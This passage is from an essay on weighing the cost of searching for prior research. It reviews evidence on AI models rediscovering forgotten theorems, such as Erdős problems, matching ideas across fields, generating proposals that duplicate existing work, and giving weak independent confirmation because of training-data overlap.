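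The length of the project matters too. For a beginner's 30-hour exercise, a 20-hour search would take more time than it could be expected to save, even if *b* is zero, because the expected saving is only 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 hours. An hour with a search engine might still be worthwhile. Short searches are often better for long projects as well, since the obvious papers turn up first. In the example with *b* = 150, if two hours would give *q* = 0.4, the expected gain is 0.12 × 250 − 2 = 28 hours, compared with 45 − 20 = 25 for the full search. This favors a quick search at the start and a longer one once the idea has survived.

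A search that finds nothing is useful as well. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the result exists falls from 30% to

*0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%*

The rule leaves out two other benefits of searching. One is the chance of finding a warning: a researcher may learn that the result is new but that the method fails in a known way, as Burns's team might have done by reading about random baselines. In the example with *b* = 300, the search falls short of breaking even by only two hours, so warnings worth more than that on average would make the search worthwhile.

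Searching for earlier work also benefits other people, because it helps prevent confused vocabulary and late corrections, which mostly take up their time. A researcher who weighs only their own benefit against the time spent searching will therefore search less than would be best for the field.

The rule also assumes that anyone who finds the result won't repeat the work. They can read the paper and still do the work, as a deliberate replication or for practice, and they lose only the part of *b* that depends on not having seen the answer.

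### Finding forgotten theorems

AI has changed *s* and *q* a good deal since Casper wrote his post. The best-known evidence comes from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,105 of them, and in October 2025 it marked 685 as open. Often that label meant only that someone had looked for a published solution and not found one.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had OpenAI's GPT-5 search for solutions to the problems marked open in a list of Erdős problems. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on another problem from the list before he found the paper that solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

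Some of the solutions were hard to find for just the reason that troubled Casper. Problem 515 takes a function *f* of a complex number (one that is smooth everywhere and isn't a polynomial) and asks whether some path to infinity keeps the integral of *|f|^(−λ)* finite for every positive *λ*. A 1984 paper had proved something more general about integrals of *e^(−F)*, where *F* is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. The link is one line:

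*F = λ log|f|, so e^(−F) = |f|^(−λ)*

The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Someone also had to check that its definition of "subharmonic" allows *F* to equal minus infinity, which happens wherever *f* is zero. Another solution appeared in a passing remark between two theorems, and most of the proof was in a separate paper in German.

These successes don't give a value for *q*, because nobody knows how many solved problems the search missed, though it apparently missed at least one. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have started posting failed AI searches on the website as weak evidence that a problem is open.

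Estimates of the time saved are rare and modest. In the same collection, Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 about a step in his research. The model gave a proof that relied on a lemma he hadn't heard of, and he estimated that this had saved him one to three hours.

A search can also improve the new work. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his colleagues had proved a theorem about what they called ratio covers. A ratio cover of a set is a smaller set of points such that every point in the original is at most a fixed multiple of one of them in every coordinate. With a factor of 2, for example, (3, 5) covers (6, 9). Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem, which wasn't yet public, and asked for similar results. GPT-5 pointed him to approximate Pareto sets, which computer scientists use to reduce a huge range of options (cars that differ in speed and economy, say) to a short list that is nearly as good.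 That line of research began with a paper from 2000.

The older theorem allowed factors arbitrarily close to 1, but its list grew with the range of the values. The new one had a fixed factor of 32, and its list didn't depend on the range. Zhivotovskiy's team found it without knowing the older work. They needed to know that work to extend their theorem to factors close to 1 while keeping the list independent of the range for convex sets.

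### Matching ideas across vocabularies

Ordinary search tools are bad at finding useful ideas from other topics. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from real cases in which a paper borrowed such an idea. Each of the 1,300 queries describes a research problem, and the tool must find the source of the borrowed idea among 151 candidates. The best of eleven standard tools ranked the source in the top ten 26% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. Two tools trained specifically on scientific papers did so only 9% and 12% of the time, presumably because their training favored papers on the same topic.

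A language model that compared the candidates in rounds got the right paper into its top ten 81% of the time. The best ordinary tool reached 70% after extra training on similar examples. The model can therefore recognise a match, and the hard part is getting the right paper in front of it. Jung and colleagues note that searching a whole library would be harder. Their examples also come from connections that some author had already made and cited, while the connections that matter most for rediscovery are ones nobody has made.

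In *Same Problem, Different Field*, Kulikowski (2026) had a language model describe what each of 109 papers computes, without naming the field or any known method. PageRank, which Google devised to rank web pages, becomes the long-run behaviour of a random walk on a network, which resembles methods for ranking journals and sports teams. Searching these descriptions instead of the abstracts raised average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how high the true matches rank, from 0.222 to 0.513. Adding standard labels, such as the kind of data and the type of problem, raised it to 0.557. Kulikowski chose methods already known to have counterparts in other fields, so the test doesn't show how often an arbitrary paper has one.

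Alignment researchers could copy this with almost no effort. A search for "activation patching" finds people who use the phrase, but a search for "set an intermediate variable to the value it would have had for a different input, and measure the change in the output" is much more likely to find Pearl's work on mediation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends repeating the search with terms from the first papers found, following citations where vocabularies differ, and deliberately looking for evidence against one's current view.

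Results stated in the middle of a paper are also hard to find. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) found that Google and AI search tools rely heavily on titles and abstracts, and got better results by indexing each theorem separately. Finding the right paper may not be enough, however. In *Re²Math* (2026), models had to find a theorem to justify a particular step in a proof. Even when given the source paper, the best model succeeded only 12.7% of the time, because it still had to locate the exact statement and check that the theorem's assumptions fitted.

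Even so, these tools probably change the answer in the harder example. If AI cuts the search from 20 hours to 2 and lowers *q* from 0.6 to 0.4, then with *b* = 300 the left side is 0.12 × 100 = 12, well above 2. AI may also shorten the research itself, which lowers *d*, but if everything in the rule shrinks in proportion, the decision stays the same.

### Ideas that repeat existing papers

AI also produces duplicates. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research proposals and papers written by language models, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts judged that 36% either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed much of one without credit. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed this for 24% of the 50, and most of the remaining cases were unconfirmed because those researchers couldn't be reached.

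One proposal's "resonance graph" turned out to be the weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected) from an earlier paper. Casper complained about people giving old ideas new names, which a language model can do in seconds.

The study didn't have the experts review human proposals under the same instructions to suspect copying, so it isn't clear from this figure that people would have done better. The proposals also came from 2024 models. The finding about detection is more useful. GPT-4o recognised deliberate copying 89% of the time when it had both the proposal and its source, and 68.5% of the time when it had to find the source through an academic search engine.

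Automatic checks can also reject new ideas as old. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 proposals in different words, and placed each source among up to 19 related papers. One existing check rejected all 380 proposals. But it also rejected 359 of them after the source had been removed, along with 96% of a separate set of 400 ideas that researchers later published. Because it rejected nearly everything, its rejections were useless for identifying copies. Liu and colleagues' own method, which compares proposals claim by claim, caught 367 of the copies and rejected only 1.5% of the later-published ideas, though the short lists of candidates made finding the source much easier than in practice.

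### A model is not an independent discoverer

The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years how few checks a certain error-correcting code needs. They asked GPT-5, which made several false starts and then proved that the number is at least *n*/2, rounded down. The researchers found a construction that reaches this bound, without AI, and thought they had settled the question. Bubeck and colleagues report that they then learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound that GPT-5 had given them. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new session, it identified Alon's paper.

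The usual distinction between rediscovery and borrowing doesn't cover this case. Guruswami and Gopalan hadn't read Alon and proved their construction differently, so it looks like a real rediscovery. The lower bound almost certainly wasn't one, because it came from a model that had probably trained on Alon's paper. They had used his proof without knowing it, so they couldn't cite him.

Agreement between a model and a paper in its training data is therefore very weak confirmation. In the earlier example, two independent reports raised even odds to 16 to 1, but a report and a copy of it raise them only to 4 to 1. The same applies when two alignment teams get an idea from the same model.

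A model can work independently of a result that was published after its training data was collected. Sébastien Bubeck, then at OpenAI, tested this with a paper on gradient descent. The paper's first version proved that a certain curve has the right shape for step sizes up to 1/*L*, where *L* measures how sharply the function bends. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/*L*, the best possible. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version, and it proved the claim up to 1.5/*L*. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, the proof differed from the one in the second version, and Bubeck checked that the model hadn't searched the web. For an older result, showing independence requires knowing what the model trained on.
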